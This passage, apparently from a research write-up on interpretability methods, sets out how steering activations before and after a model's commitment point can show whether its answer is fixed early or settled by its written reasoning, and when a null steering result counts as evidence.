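| Condition | Answer settled before it is written | Readable answer not yet a decision | Written reasoning settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token, model writes its own reasoning | Margin shifts before the reasoning begins, and many answers change | Answers change no more than with random vectors | Answers change only where the reasoning changes |
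| Last prompt token, original reasoning forced | Some answers still change if the text has no causal role | Answers change no more than with random vectors | Answers stay the same |
| Reasoning, before commitment | Many answers change | The next option named may change, but rarely the answer | Answers change where steering alters a necessary step |
| Reasoning, after commitment | The text changes, but few answers do | The next option named may change, but rarely the answer | Answers still change if steering alters a necessary step |
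| Answer slot | Answer changes if the push exceeds the margin | Same | Same |
| From the answer onwards | First answer token stays the same, while explanation and tone may change | Same | Same |

Steering across the whole prompt should produce the same pattern of results as steering at the last prompt token, but it gives the vector more opportunity to act. The bold version of the early view holds that the model fixes its answer while processing the prompt, before the reasoning begins, so it predicts that steering anywhere in the reasoning window will change few answers.

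The most informative comparison is between steering before and after the model commits to an answer. The experimenter can find the commitment time from an unsteered run, then steer equally long stretches of reasoning before and after it. If steering works much better before commitment, the model's preference did become harder to change. If it works equally well in both stretches, the commitment time marks when the model settled on an answer in the unsteered run, but its preference didn't become harder to change after that. The two stretches need similar content, though, because the last step of a calculation may be sensitive to steering wherever the commitment falls.

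The sceptics' column is the least firm, because Han and colleagues do not claim that models decide late. If steering along a probe's direction from the last prompt token flips answers, that would show that the direction matters in this setting, but it would not refute their general warning about probes. In the forced-reasoning row, an unchanged answer would count against a direct route from the early state to the answer, but not against early commitment. An answer that forms early could still reach the reply through the text, as the early values did in Kudo and colleagues' sums.

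### When a null result is evidence

A null result counts against a direction when the experiment meets four conditions. The steering window must include a position that can affect the answer. A positive control of comparable difficulty must have passed with the same code, model and window. The experimenter must have tried several layers and raised the strength until replies began to break down. Finally, the margin must have moved by less than a limit set in advance. Without that limit, a small change is not evidence of no change, as Han and colleagues point out about their own swap.

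Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an experiment steers the last prompt token on 300 answer-first questions. The positive control moves the margin by 4 and flips most of the answers. The vector under test flips none, and its average effect on the margin is between −0.1 and 0.1 at every strength and layer. This is strong evidence that adding the vector at that token has almost no influence on these answers. If steering had begun one token later, the same 300 unchanged answers would provide no evidence for this.

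Even the well-timed null result applies only to the vector and window tested. The model might hold the same information at several earlier positions and restore it through attention, as may have happened after the mid-layer patches in noughts and crosses. To test for this, the experimenter could steer all the prompt tokens across a band of layers, or remove the direction from all of them. If the margin still doesn't move while an equally broad positive control succeeds, redundancy becomes a much less likely explanation. The model could still represent its answer along another direction that this vector doesn't affect.
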